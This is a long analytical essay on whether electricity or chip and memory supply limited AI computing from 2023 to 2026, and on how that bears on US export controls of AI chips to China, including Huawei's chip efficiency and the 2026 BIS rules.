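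Distance adds little delay, since light travels 3,000 kilometers through optical fiber in about 15 milliseconds. But if the sites exchange changes every 30 seconds, an 8-second transfer seriously interrupts training unless they can keep computing while the data moves. Developers can buy more fiber capacity, compress the changes or exchange them less often. The last option lets the copies of the model diverge, which can make training less effective.

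Sevilla and Troynikov think developers will probably build single sites of several gigawatts before they split work across distant sites. A single site needs no long-distance network, requires dealing with one utility and one set of permits instead of a dozen, and lets engineers repair and upgrade the whole cluster in one place. Microsoft's Wisconsin project shows that single sites still had room to grow in late 2026. Google DeepMind's multi-campus runs show that splitting the work is feasible, though at far less than 10 GW.

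Splitting a run across sites helps most when the obstacle is local, such as a substation that cannot deliver another gigawatt. It doesn't ease a shortage of power plants if all the sites are on the same grid, because the twelve still need 10 GW between them. It also spreads the risk of delay. If one of the twelve connections is a year late, the developer can start with eleven-twelfths of the power, whereas a single campus might have to wait for one large transmission line.

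### Data centers in orbit

Orbital data centers were still at an exploratory stage in mid-2026. Works in Progress mentions that Google was looking into one powered by solar panels. In a suitable orbit, the panels would get almost constant sunlight, and the data center would need no grid connection. However, sunlight in space delivers about 1.36 kilowatts per square meter, so a 131 MW site would need nearly 0.4 square kilometers of panels if they converted a quarter of it. The site would also need large radiators, because there is no air or water in orbit to carry heat away. Rockets would have to lift all of this along with the chips, and technicians could not easily replace failed chips.

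## Whether power or chips set the pace from 2023 to 2026

In October 2025 the chief executive of Microsoft said that the company had AI chips it could not plug in. Eleven weeks later the chief executive of TSMC said that the bottleneck was TSMC's own output and that power was not yet a problem. By October 2026 a senior banker at Goldman Sachs was calling power "probably the forever bottleneck".

To judge whether power or chips limited AI computing in 2025, we have to look for signs of which one lay idle and which had run out. We can't test it directly by rerunning the year with more electrical transformers or more wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips).

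### Signs of a shortage

| Sign | Points to | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Finished buildings without electricity | Power | The building may be meant for ordinary cloud customers, as in Santa Clara |
| Chips in storage | Power or construction | Companies that expect a delay order fewer chips |
| Powered halls without hardware | Chips | The owner may lack a tenant or money |
| Sold-out wafers or memory | Chips | Buyers may order more than they need |
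| Rising rents for GPUs | Either | A rented GPU comes with its electricity |

GPU rents rise when either chips or powered data center space is short, because a rented GPU is already housed and running. Rents alone therefore don't prove a chip shortage, though analysts often cite them as proof. Memory and wafer prices are a better guide because they don't include the power needed to run the chips.

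An absence of stockpiled chips proves little either. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, reports that Amazon's managers say the company usually buys servers only "a few months" before a data center opens. A company that expects to wait for power places a smaller order. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that smaller orders give chipmakers less reason to expand. A power shortage in one year can therefore help cause a chip shortage a few years later.

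Like grid queues, order books can overstate demand. During the chip shortage that followed the pandemic, customers booked the same chips twice to be sure of getting them, and manufacturers who expanded to meet those orders ended up with too much capacity.

### 2023: too few finished chips

The evidence for 2023 is the least disputed. According to CNAS, advanced packaging was a binding constraint on AI chip production that year. This step joins a chip's processors to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data quickly. Nearly every major AI chip depends on a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS. In November, Fortune (2023) described Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as struggling to meet demand from buyers such as Elon Musk.

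TSMC expanded its packaging lines but was slower to build the factories that make the chips themselves. The business newsletter Stratechery points out in *TSMC Risk* that the company's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, even though OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. Memory makers were losing money at the time and also cut their investment. A new chip factory takes two to three years to build, so these decisions mattered most in 2026.

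### 2024 and 2025: complaints about power

CNAS concludes that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, citing CSIS's report on US electricity supply. That report came out in March 2025, so it could not cover most of 2025. Much of the other evidence that power was holding back AI computing comes from executives' statements.

The best-known remark came from Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who appeared with OpenAI's Sam Altman on the podcast BG2 Pod on October 31, 2025. The host, Brad Gerstner, asked about Huang's prediction that there would be no glut of computing capacity for two or three years. Nadella answered that the biggest issue was power, and that Microsoft might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can’t plug in", Tom's Hardware reported. TechSpot quotes him as adding that the problem was a lack of "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready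 for equipment.

This is fairly good evidence, because a chief executive gains little by telling investors that expensive chips are sitting in storage. But Nadella gave no number, and he was describing a shortage of finished buildings near a power supply. Some of that shortage could have come from a lack of construction crews, which more power from the utility would not have fixed.

Other executives had more to gain from blaming power. OpenAI was asking for federal investment in power plants at the time, according to TechSpot. Huang said in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, partly because of its advantage in electricity. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China, and restricting those sales looks less useful if electricity decides the race. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2025 only that the company kept wanting more compute than it had built, which would be true whether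 chips or power were short.

The chip supply chain was also running close to its limit. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used more than 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its most advanced processor wafers. More packaging and memory would therefore have meant more AI chips. Buyers with powered space could have used them at once, while Microsoft would have had more chips in storage.

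Estimates of the power used by the world's AI data centers are too uncertain to show how common Microsoft's problem was. They could be off by tens of gigawatts, enough to hide several gigawatts of idle chips. Power is the likelier limit for new sites in the United States in these two years, but the case is weaker for the world as a whole.

### Epoch AI's case that power was a smaller problem

Six weeks after Nadella's remark, Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (December 2025) challenged the idea that China would win the AI race by default because it builds power plants faster.

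Its first premise is that US electricity supply stagnated because demand did, not because the country had lost the ability to build. Electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, barely changed in twenty years, and they should have risen if demand had been straining supply. This is a reasonable inference about the past, but it doesn't show how quickly utilities and turbine makers can respond to a sudden jump in demand.

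Epoch expected US AI data centers to need 30 to 80 GW by 2030 and assumed 100 GW to be safe. That is about 10 percent of the country's peak capacity and would mean growth of 2 to 3 percent a year, a rate last seen around the 1980s.

Epoch then argues that three sources could supply 100 GW between them:

| Source | Potential by 2030 | Epoch's allowance | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Over 200 GW of turbines from GE Vernova and Siemens | About 80% available at the peak | Most turbines go abroad, and AI's share is unknown |
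| Solar | 200 GW of new panels | A fifth, or 40 GW | PJM's 13% credit would make it 26 GW |
| Flexible connections | 76 to 126 GW | Tens of gigawatts | Nobody has tried this at such a scale |

The gas figure is much smaller if it includes only turbines likely to go to the United States. GE Vernova earned about 40 percent of its revenue there and Siemens about 20 percent. If their turbine sales follow the same pattern, the two companies' planned output for 2026 to 2030 would give the country about 72 GW, of which 57 GW would count toward meeting peak demand. Adding Epoch's 40 GW of solar brings the total to 97 GW, but that has to serve every new customer, not just AI. Mitsubishi and smaller turbine makers would add some more. Epoch's conclusion therefore depends heavily on data centers accepting curtailment or AI companies outbidding other buyers.

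Epoch's last premise is that AI companies would outbid other buyers for power. Chips cost about ten times as much as power in a leading data center, so the companies could afford electricity even if its price tripled. The cost of a 1 GW site supports this, but until about 2030 higher bids will mostly determine who gets the turbines rather than increase the supply.

Epoch concludes that power will add "months — but not years" to construction, and that the country will probably have enough electricity for AI until 2030. It acknowledges that a single training run needing 4 to 16 GW in one place would be harder to supply, though developers could split it among sites.

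The quick construction of Colossus 2 and Abilene fits this conclusion, while GE Vernova's growing backlog counts against it. But even a delay of months matters when capacity is growing quickly. If the industry's power capacity grew 2.3-fold a year, as it has at the largest sites, and every site opened six months late, a third less capacity would be running at any given moment. Nadella's complaint and Epoch's optimism are compatible, because Epoch was asking whether power would stop AI from growing over five years and Nadella was talking about that autumn.

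### January 2026: the view from TSMC

On TSMC's earnings call of January 15, 2026, a Citigroup analyst asked the chief executive, C. C. Wei, whether the company considered electricity when it planned its factories (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Wei said he had put the same question to cloud companies, which buy from TSMC's customers. They told him that they had started working on their power supply five or six years earlier and that silicon from TSMC was the bottleneck. Wei said TSMC had also looked at the supply of turbines, cooling systems and server racks and found no problem "so far". He later said that power was not the bottleneck yet and that the United States still had plenty.

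Wei had a strong reason to get this right, because TSMC was about to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in a year, up from $40.9 billion. He admitted he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real. If it wasn't, TSMC would be left with factories it didn't need.

The cloud companies had a reason to play down any trouble with power, because admitting to it would have encouraged TSMC to build less. Their claim to have planned five or six years ahead is also hard to believe in full, since it would mean they foresaw the AI boom in about 2020, and it is hard to reconcile with what Nadella had said in October. Wei's report is good evidence that the largest buyers wanted more chips than TSMC could make, but much weaker evidence that they had places with enough power to run them all.

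Stratechery went further and argued that TSMC's caution had already cost the big technology companies revenue. It quoted executives of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta saying that demand exceeded supply, and took Wei's remark as proof that the shortage was of chips. This looks wrong for Microsoft, because its finance chief made the quoted statement on October 29, 2025, two days before Nadella said that the company's problem was not a shortage of chips.

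### The wafer and memory shortages of 2026

The evidence for a chip shortage became much stronger during 2026. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) argue that wafers were short because all the main families of AI chips were moving to TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which until then had mostly served phones and personal computers. They estimated that AI would take just under 60 percent of that process's output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. TSMC could not install more machines because it had run out of space in its cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where it makes chips.

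CNAS reports that TSMC's 3-nanometer lines ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 and at around 100 percent or more from late 2025, partly because TSMC put off maintenance. TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips. The spare capacity in early 2025 doesn't mean that AI chips were plentiful then, since Nvidia's leading chips still used an older process.

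The main way to get more wafers for AI chips was to divert them from phones. Chiam and colleagues calculated that if TSMC gave AI a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers meant for phones in 2026, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's new Rubin chips. But those chips would also need memory, which was at least as scarce. A gigabyte of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in AI chips takes three to four times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and each new generation of AI chip uses more HBM. CNAS found that some memory prices rose by more than 600 percent in 2025.

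Buyers' actions are stronger evidence than their statements. According to Epoch AI, all three major suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had effectively sold out, and large customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix. In April 2026, Meta decided to keep some older servers running longer because it could not buy new ones fast enough. A company in that position has electricity for servers and is waiting for hardware.

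CNAS collected 16 statements by executives, made between October 2025 and April 2026, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Nine name chips, wafers or memory as the problem, and of those, four come from chip companies and five from OpenAI and Musk. The listed executives from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft complain only of too little supply, capacity or compute. The most telling remark is from Altman, who said in February 2026 that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was again chips, although OpenAI had recently been lobbying for power plants.

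CNAS and SemiAnalysis, which Chiam and colleagues write for, both have interests of their own. CNAS wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, and a shortage at home strengthens its case. SemiAnalysis sells detailed models of the chip industry. But prices and refused orders don't depend on either organization's opinion.

The packaging shortage, which had been the limit in 2023, was easing by then. The research firm TrendForce expected the gap between packaging supply and demand to narrow from about 20 percent to 10 percent during 2026, according to TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*. Nvidia had reserved roughly half of the year's output, according to Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain*, so the relief was uneven. In July, AI chipmakers were still short of both packaging and advanced wafers, according to *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor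 supply chain* (Chen, 2026). In September, *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) described a memory shortage that had spread across industries.

### Autumn 2026: warnings about power return

Analysts at the investment bank Morgan Stanley wrote in autumn 2026 that chipmakers were building more semiconductors "than there are places to put them". According to Bryant, they estimated that US developers would have about a third less electricity through 2028 than they needed to run the chips the bank expected manufacturers to sell. The gap would be smaller if shortages of wafers and memory kept chip sales below the bank's forecast.

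Musk has given similar warnings, each time while offering to solve the problem. In January 2026 he said the choice was to "hit the chip wall or make a fab" (a chip factory), and soon afterwards he was preparing to build one. By October his company wanted to put processors in orbit because there was too little room for them on Earth.

Goldman Sachs published its own warning that month. Mills (2026) reports in *The AI race is hitting an energy wall* that the bank expected data centers' power demand to grow by 170 percent between 2025 and 2030 and saw energy as the biggest risk to trillions of dollars of spending. Jason Tofsky, who runs the part of the bank that arranges finance for digital infrastructure, used the phrase "forever bottleneck."

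Tofsky had made the same case to investors in May, in *Investing in the Architecture of AI's Future* (Seevers, Tofsky and McConathy, 2026). Seevers and McConathy work for Goldman's alternative investments arm, which manages more than $625 billion. As Fortune (2026) summarizes the paper, businesses such as power generation, grid equipment and cooling earn about 10 percent of AI profits but account for all of the physical chokepoints, while chip and memory makers account for none. Memory makers had sold out when the paper appeared, so this was plainly wrong about May 2026, though it may prove more accurate as a forecast.

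Goldman also reported that developers canceled or significantly delayed 86 projects between January and October 2026, and it linked 76 of them directly to local opposition. This complicates the bank's message, because more power plants would not have helped projects that neighbors blocked for reasons other than power supply.

### What developers promised and what they delivered

The research firm Currence tracks 777 announced data centers of more than 50 MW each. It found that more than a quarter of the capacity due in 2025 missed its completion date, and that developers of another 10 percent of projects quietly moved the date back (Patrizio 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*).

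About 16 GW of data center capacity was due in 2026, but in July builders were working on only about 5 GW of it, with no visible progress on the other 11 GW. Currence expected 30 to 50 percent of the year's capacity to be late. A data center usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, so if work on the 11 GW had not started by July, nearly 70 percent would be late. The forecast therefore looks optimistic, unless Currence's count misses a good deal of construction.

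The longer-term pipeline is even less certain. The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie counted 241 GW of planned US data centers at the end of 2025, only a third of which were under active development (Munis, 2026, *‘A bend in the trajectory’*). Developers added 25 GW to the pipeline in the fourth quarter, half as much as in the third.

Late projects don't translate directly into lost AI computing. Colossus 2 added about 1 GW of IT power, or 1.4 GW of facility power, between October 2025 and late November 2026, which is large compared with the 5 GW that Currence saw under construction. Companies that had never built a data center accounted for almost half of the planned US capacity, according to BloombergNEF figures that Bryant cites. One of them, SB Energy, had contracts for 8.8 GW and no data center in operation. The leading AI developers probably received a larger share of the capacity they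 were promised than the totals suggest.

### Causes of delay other than power

Power limited a project if it would have opened sooner with more electricity at the site. This was the case for the Australian operator NEXTDC, which removed about A$140 million of contracts from its forecast because a power line had stalled, according to Second Order by TKN's *AI Data Centers Stack* (2026). Ben Hertz-Shargel of Wood Mackenzie told Munis that many US utilities also cannot add lines or power plants fast enough.

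Labor is a separate limit. Bryant mentions top electricians earning salaries of $750,000, which suggests that some builders cannot hire enough of them at ordinary wages. Electricians also build substations and power plants, so a shortage of them can look like a shortage of power.

Financing became a larger concern during 2026 as borrowing costs rose and lenders grew more selective. Delays make financing harder still. Nscale, a London startup, has a $44.6 billion contract to supply Anthropic with computing, and Anthropic may be able to leave without penalty if Nscale misses its deadlines. Lenders have to consider that risk before construction starts, so a project held up by an expected wait for electricity can be recorded as one that failed to raise finance.

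Local opposition is the hardest to separate from the shortage of power. Some residents object to noise or lost land, but many are angry about their electricity bills, which they blame on data centers. In those places, a shortage of power plants helped to produce the opposition. Oracle's planned data center in New Mexico ran into trouble over permits for the pipeline that would bring gas to the site, which is a problem of both power and permission.

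Local opposition probably explains little of the capacity that was late in 2026, since neighbors usually stop a project before construction starts, but it matters more for later years. After the midterm elections in November 2026, the bank UBS estimated that about 30 percent of the US capacity planned for 2028 was at risk of a pause (Sean, 2026, *SOX plunges 12.2% as midterm backlash hits AI chip demand timing*). An index of chipmakers' shares fell 12.2 percent on November 5, its worst day since March 2020, after Meta's president said the results would make it harder to build data centers.

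### Where each claim holds

Most of these claims can be true together, because they concern different companies and places.

| Company | When | What happened | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | October 2025 | Had chips but too few powered buildings | Power and construction |
| Google | Early 2026 | Analysts cut their forecast of its 2026 chip output from 4 million to 3 million for lack of packaging | Chips |
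| OpenAI | February and March 2026 | Executives named chips, then memory | Chips |
| Meta | April 2026 | Kept old servers because new ones were scarce | Chips |
| NEXTDC | October 2026 | Lost expected revenue when a power line stalled | Power |

Contracts explain much of the difference. A company that reserved wafers early but land late runs short of power, and one that did the reverse runs short of chips. How a company gets its electricity also matters. Oracle chose on-site gas plants for its OpenAI campuses to avoid depending on the grid, while Wood Mackenzie found that Google and Meta relied more on grid connections.

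Region matters for a similar reason. CNAS notes that when executives call chips the tightest limit, they are already counting the data centers they can build abroad. A US company that can't get power in Virginia may still be able to install its chips abroad. If it had to build everything in the United States, power might be the limit again. Epoch argues that in China, a shortage of good chips would hold back AI computing even with unlimited electricity.

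A new campus needs a power connection before it can run anything, but an existing one already has electricity, and its owner can raise output by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. Bryant reports that BloombergNEF sees such replacements as a stopgap until new sites are ready. A shortage of power therefore increases demand for the newest chips. For a cloud company with full data centers, Nadella's account could be true of its new sites and Wei's of its existing ones.

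The most confident statements disagree because they describe different years. Chips were the limit in 2023. In 2024 and 2025, power probably held back more new US sites than chips did, while packaging and memory limited the global supply of chips. For most of 2026, the evidence favors chips as the limit, even though many data centers were late, because buyers were bidding up the price of memory and TSMC was refusing orders. *AI infrastructure boom shifts from chip race to supply-chain race* (Davison, 2026) reports that the research firm GlobalData found demand outrunning the supply of semiconductors, memory and power at the same time.

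Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs are mainly describing the years after 2026, and the expected supply dates make their case reasonable. Epoch expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, and Wei expects TSMC's new factories to add significant capacity in 2028 and 2029. Turbines ordered from GE Vernova in mid-2026 arrive in 2031. If those dates hold, chips will become easier to get two or three years before large gas plants do, and power could again become the main limit in the United States around 2028. Cloud companies that expect this would order fewer chips, and TSMC would have spent more than $50 billion a year on factories whose output it couldn't sell.

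## What scarce power does to chip export controls

US export controls aim to leave China short of advanced AI chips. If electricity limits AI more than chips do, the controls may be restricting the wrong thing, because China builds power plants many times faster than the United States does.

### Electricity and compute in the two countries

In 2024 China added about 430 GW of generating capacity, according to its energy regulator. The United States added just under 50 GW of large plants and batteries, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Solar panels and wind turbines made up more than four-fifths of China's additions, so its dependable supply grew by much less than 430 GW. Growth in electricity use is a better guide. China's use rose by about 600 TWh in 2024, more than all the world's data centers used in 2025.

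China's stock of AI chips is much harder to count, because smuggled chips don't appear in published sales figures. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 estimate by a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds up four sources. It converts every chip to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do as many calculations per second.

| Where China's compute comes from | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
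|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips in other countries, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk estimate started from the computing that China's AI industry needs and also reached 2.8 million, though its author warned that both figures could be wrong by similar amounts. The least certain part of the estimate for computing inside China is the number of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the median estimate at 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, which would raise the total inside China from 1.8 million to 2 million.

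Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, by an Epoch count that ChinaTalk cites. The United States hosted around 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). If that share applies to the whole stock, the United States has about 15 million H100-equivalents, eight times as many as China has on its own soil. Google alone owns about 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. That is more than the upper end of ChinaTalk's estimate for all the compute Chinese companies can use, at home or abroad.

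### What inefficient chips cost in electricity

A country with plenty of electricity can use less efficient chips. If a Chinese chip does half as much work per watt as an American one, a Chinese data center can do the same amount of computing by drawing twice the power. People who think China's electricity supply will determine the outcome of the AI race often rely on this argument.

In 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis made the best-known comparison, between Nvidia's GB200 rack and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips spread over 16 racks. The last row of the table below adds 40 percent for cooling and electrical losses.

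| | Nvidia GB200 rack | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 72 | 384 |
| Computing capacity, in H100-equivalents | 182 | 303 |
| Power of the system | 145 kW | 559 kW |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 0.8 kW | 1.8 kW |
| The same, with cooling and losses | 1.1 kW | 2.6 kW |

Huawei's system therefore needs 2.3 times as much electricity for the same computing. Its newer Ascend 950 may be more efficient, but Nvidia also has a newer design, Rubin. Epoch AI reports Nvidia's claim that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell, the generation in the table. Sellers usually base such figures on favorable workloads. If the claim held generally and Huawei had made no progress since the 910C, Huawei would need about twelve times as much electricity as Nvidia for the same computing.

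Even so, China can easily supply the power that its less efficient chips waste. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the computing capacity of 880,000 H100s. At 2.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, they need 2.3 GW. Chips as efficient as Nvidia's GB200 would need 1 GW for the same computing capacity. The difference of 1.3 GW is little more than the capacity China added on an average day in 2024. Supplying it from solar panels, which generate nothing at night, would take several days' worth of additions.

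The extra electricity also costs little compared with the chips. Drawing an extra 1.5 kilowatts all year costs about $790 at $60 per megawatt-hour. Epoch assumes a price of $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the version with the faster memory. That chip does about half as much computing as an H100, so matching one H100 with Huawei chips costs about $40,000. Nvidia's B300 sells for roughly $40,000 and does about 2.5 times as much as an H100, so the same amount of computing costs about $16,000. The $24,000 difference would pay for about thirty years of the extra electricity.

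### More power does not make more chips

Epoch estimates that Nvidia will ship the equivalent of about 23 million H100s in 2026. To match that with Huawei's chips, China would need about 60 GW of power, or 520 TWh a year at full load, which is less than the growth in its electricity use in 2024. But Huawei would have to make 39 million Ascend chips, 26 times as many as Epoch expects.

Accepting lower efficiency makes the chip shortage worse. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, and each extra chip needs more silicon and memory. *Why America Wins*, an essay by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, notes that Huawei's CloudMatrix needs about twice the wafer area and twice the memory area of Nvidia's system for the same performance. That comparison is for a CloudMatrix with TSMC processors and Samsung memory, and the essay predicts that the gap will grow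 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese suppliers.

Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's chip production. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch estimates for 2026, only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 use slower memory, which is good enough when a model processes the user's request but a handicap when it generates the answer. About 430,000 depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before the United States restricted it in December 2024, or smuggled in afterwards. The remaining 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

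Other Chinese chip designers add relatively little compute. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count, and its rivals compete with it for the same memory. Epoch assumes that Huawei's share of the output of CXMT, the main Chinese memory supplier, will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as those rivals grow. Even smuggling in ten times Huawei's entire domestic memory supply in 2028 would raise its output to only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

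These figures compare the chips' rated performance. Huawei's software is less mature, so its chips probably fall further behind in actual use. Epoch reports that the Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, failed to complete a run, and went back to Nvidia. But some kinds of inference depend more on memory speed than on calculations per second. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's output using only Chinese-made memory would rise from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028.

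Chinese companies' choices also suggest that chips limit them more than electricity does. American firms have looked abroad for power, but Chinese companies could get electricity more easily at home. They still use about a million H100-equivalents in other countries, with the largest projects in Southeast Asia. Some of those chips presumably serve foreign customers who benefit from a nearby data center, but many are leading Nvidia models that US rules keep out of China.

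Cheap electricity does give China some advantages. A Chinese company with spare power can keep its old chips running when it buys better ones. These advantages could become much larger in the 2030s. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is about as much as the United States has now, though still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. At the 910C's efficiency, Huawei's chips would need 31 to 47 GW. The United States would struggle to connect that much power in a year, but China probably would not. AI Futures Project likewise thought that energy would not be a big obstacle for the United States in 2027 and 2028, but that a later date for transformative AI would favor China.

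### What an exported chip displaces

When Nvidia sells a chip abroad, another buyer may have to go without. This loss to other buyers is the export's displacement, and it depends on which input is scarce. In the earlier example, Country A has a million chips, while Country B has 200,000 and plenty of spare electricity. Suppose A sends B 200,000 more chips.

| What limits Country A | A's chips in operation, before and after | B's chips in operation, before and after | A's lead, before and after |
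|---|---|---|---|
| Power, with enough for 800,000 chips | 800,000 → 800,000 | 200,000 → 400,000 | 4 to 1 → 2 to 1 |
| Chips, with power for all of them | 1,000,000 → 800,000 | 200,000 → 400,000 | 5 to 1 → 2 to 1 |

In the first row, A exports only chips that it could not power, so it loses no computing. This is the strongest economic reason to relax export controls during a power shortage. But A's lead over B still halves. If the controls are meant to limit what B can do, an export that takes no computing from A can undermine them as much as one that takes a fifth of A's computing.

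A power shortage in the United States doesn't eliminate displacement by itself, because a cloud company could put the same chip in Norway or Canada. The chip is surplus only if nowhere that American and allied companies are willing to build has the power to run it.

Displacement can also happen in the factory. Nvidia's H200, an older chip, does as many calculations as the H100 and carries 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, while a B300 carries 288. If memory limits production, making 100,000 H200s for China uses memory that could have gone into 49,000 B300s. China would gain the computing power of 100,000 H100s, and the United States and its allies would lose that of about 122,000. If American electricity were the limit instead, and the B300s could not be powered there or in allied countries, the loss would be zero.

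The evidence points to a shortage of chips and memory for most of 2026, so exports that year probably displaced a good deal. The same exports could displace much less in 2028 if chips become plentiful before large gas plants do. A license officer has to guess how much an export will displace, because factories decide what to make months before the chips reach a data center.

### Who depends more on efficient chips

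A shortage of power makes efficient chips more valuable. By the rates in the table above, a data center owner with 100 MW and no prospect of more could get about 91,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia's GB200 racks or about 38,000 from Huawei's system. At the H100 rental price of $2.40 an hour, the additional 53,000 would bring in $1.1 billion a year if customers rented all of them. Servers and network equipment for 100 MW cost about $2 billion, which the extra revenue would cover in about two years, so the owner would do better to buy Nvidia's chips than to accept Huawei's for free.

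Scarce power strengthens the chip chokepoint because the most efficient chips come from TSMC's most advanced factories. The effect is mainly in places with crowded grids, such as Ireland, Germany and parts of the United States. A government there that lost access to Nvidia's chips couldn't easily replace them with Huawei's less efficient ones, even if Huawei had enough to sell.

China, by contrast, has the electricity to run inefficient chips, so denying it Nvidia's performance per watt does it little harm. The controls hurt China by limiting how many chips it can buy or make and how much each one can do. A power shortage in the West therefore increases Washington's leverage over friendly countries more than over China, the target of the controls. Huawei's chips would also be less of a handicap in the Gulf, where energy is plentiful.

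### What the rules allowed in late 2026

The United States relaxed its rules on direct sales to China at the start of 2026 and tightened its rules on computing in third countries toward the end of the year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15. It lets officials review sales of the H200 and weaker chips to China case by case, where they previously presumed denial. More powerful chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin, still face that presumption. An exporter may ship China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers.

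The rule also includes a displacement test, which requires the exporter to certify that the sale won't delay any American order for its advanced chips, and that it won't divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The rule names chip factories but covers memory only indirectly. Using scarce memory for H200s would break the first condition if it delayed an American order for a newer chip.

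The test doesn't consider electricity, but a power shortage can change the result. A company that cannot power more chips will not order them, so there is no order for an export to delay. In a year of power shortages, Nvidia could truthfully sign the certificate for a large number of chips. This would have been harder in 2026, when Nvidia wanted more capacity from TSMC than it could get, although the H200 uses an older manufacturing process than the one in shortest supply.

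So far the policy has mattered little. On July 14, 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Kessler had also pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Larger sales would have an immediate effect because China has the electricity to run the chips. Every 100,000 H200s would add compute equal to 11 percent of what Huawei is expected to produce in 2026, and would need only about 0.2 GW.

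Chinese companies' branches abroad face stricter treatment than buyers in China. Exports to them need a license wherever they are, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains, and officials still review applications with a presumption of denial. But a Chinese company could avoid this rule by renting someone else's chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, now requires exporters to get a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that supplies significant computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already do this have 90 days to get a license.

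The threshold is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million in total processing performance, the measure that US rules use for chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, which would draw a little over 1.5 MW. If the government enforced the rule strictly, it could cover much of the largest source of compute in ChinaTalk's estimate, and China's spare electricity would not help replace that compute.

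However, the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what social media users and online shoppers see. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, uses a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, which is the biggest single uncertainty in ChinaTalk's count of remote computing. The same chips can often run a recommender system and train a language model on the same day, so enforcement depends on knowing what a customer's software does.

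The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials see a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. A US firm that wants Brazilian hydropower can therefore take its chips to Brazil without a license, but a Brazilian firm needs one to import them.

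### The Gulf's offer: energy and capital for chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have money and energy but no advanced chip industry. Both are in a group of countries for which US rules require an export license, a requirement the November rule restored to the regulations. Washington can therefore set conditions before any large shipment.

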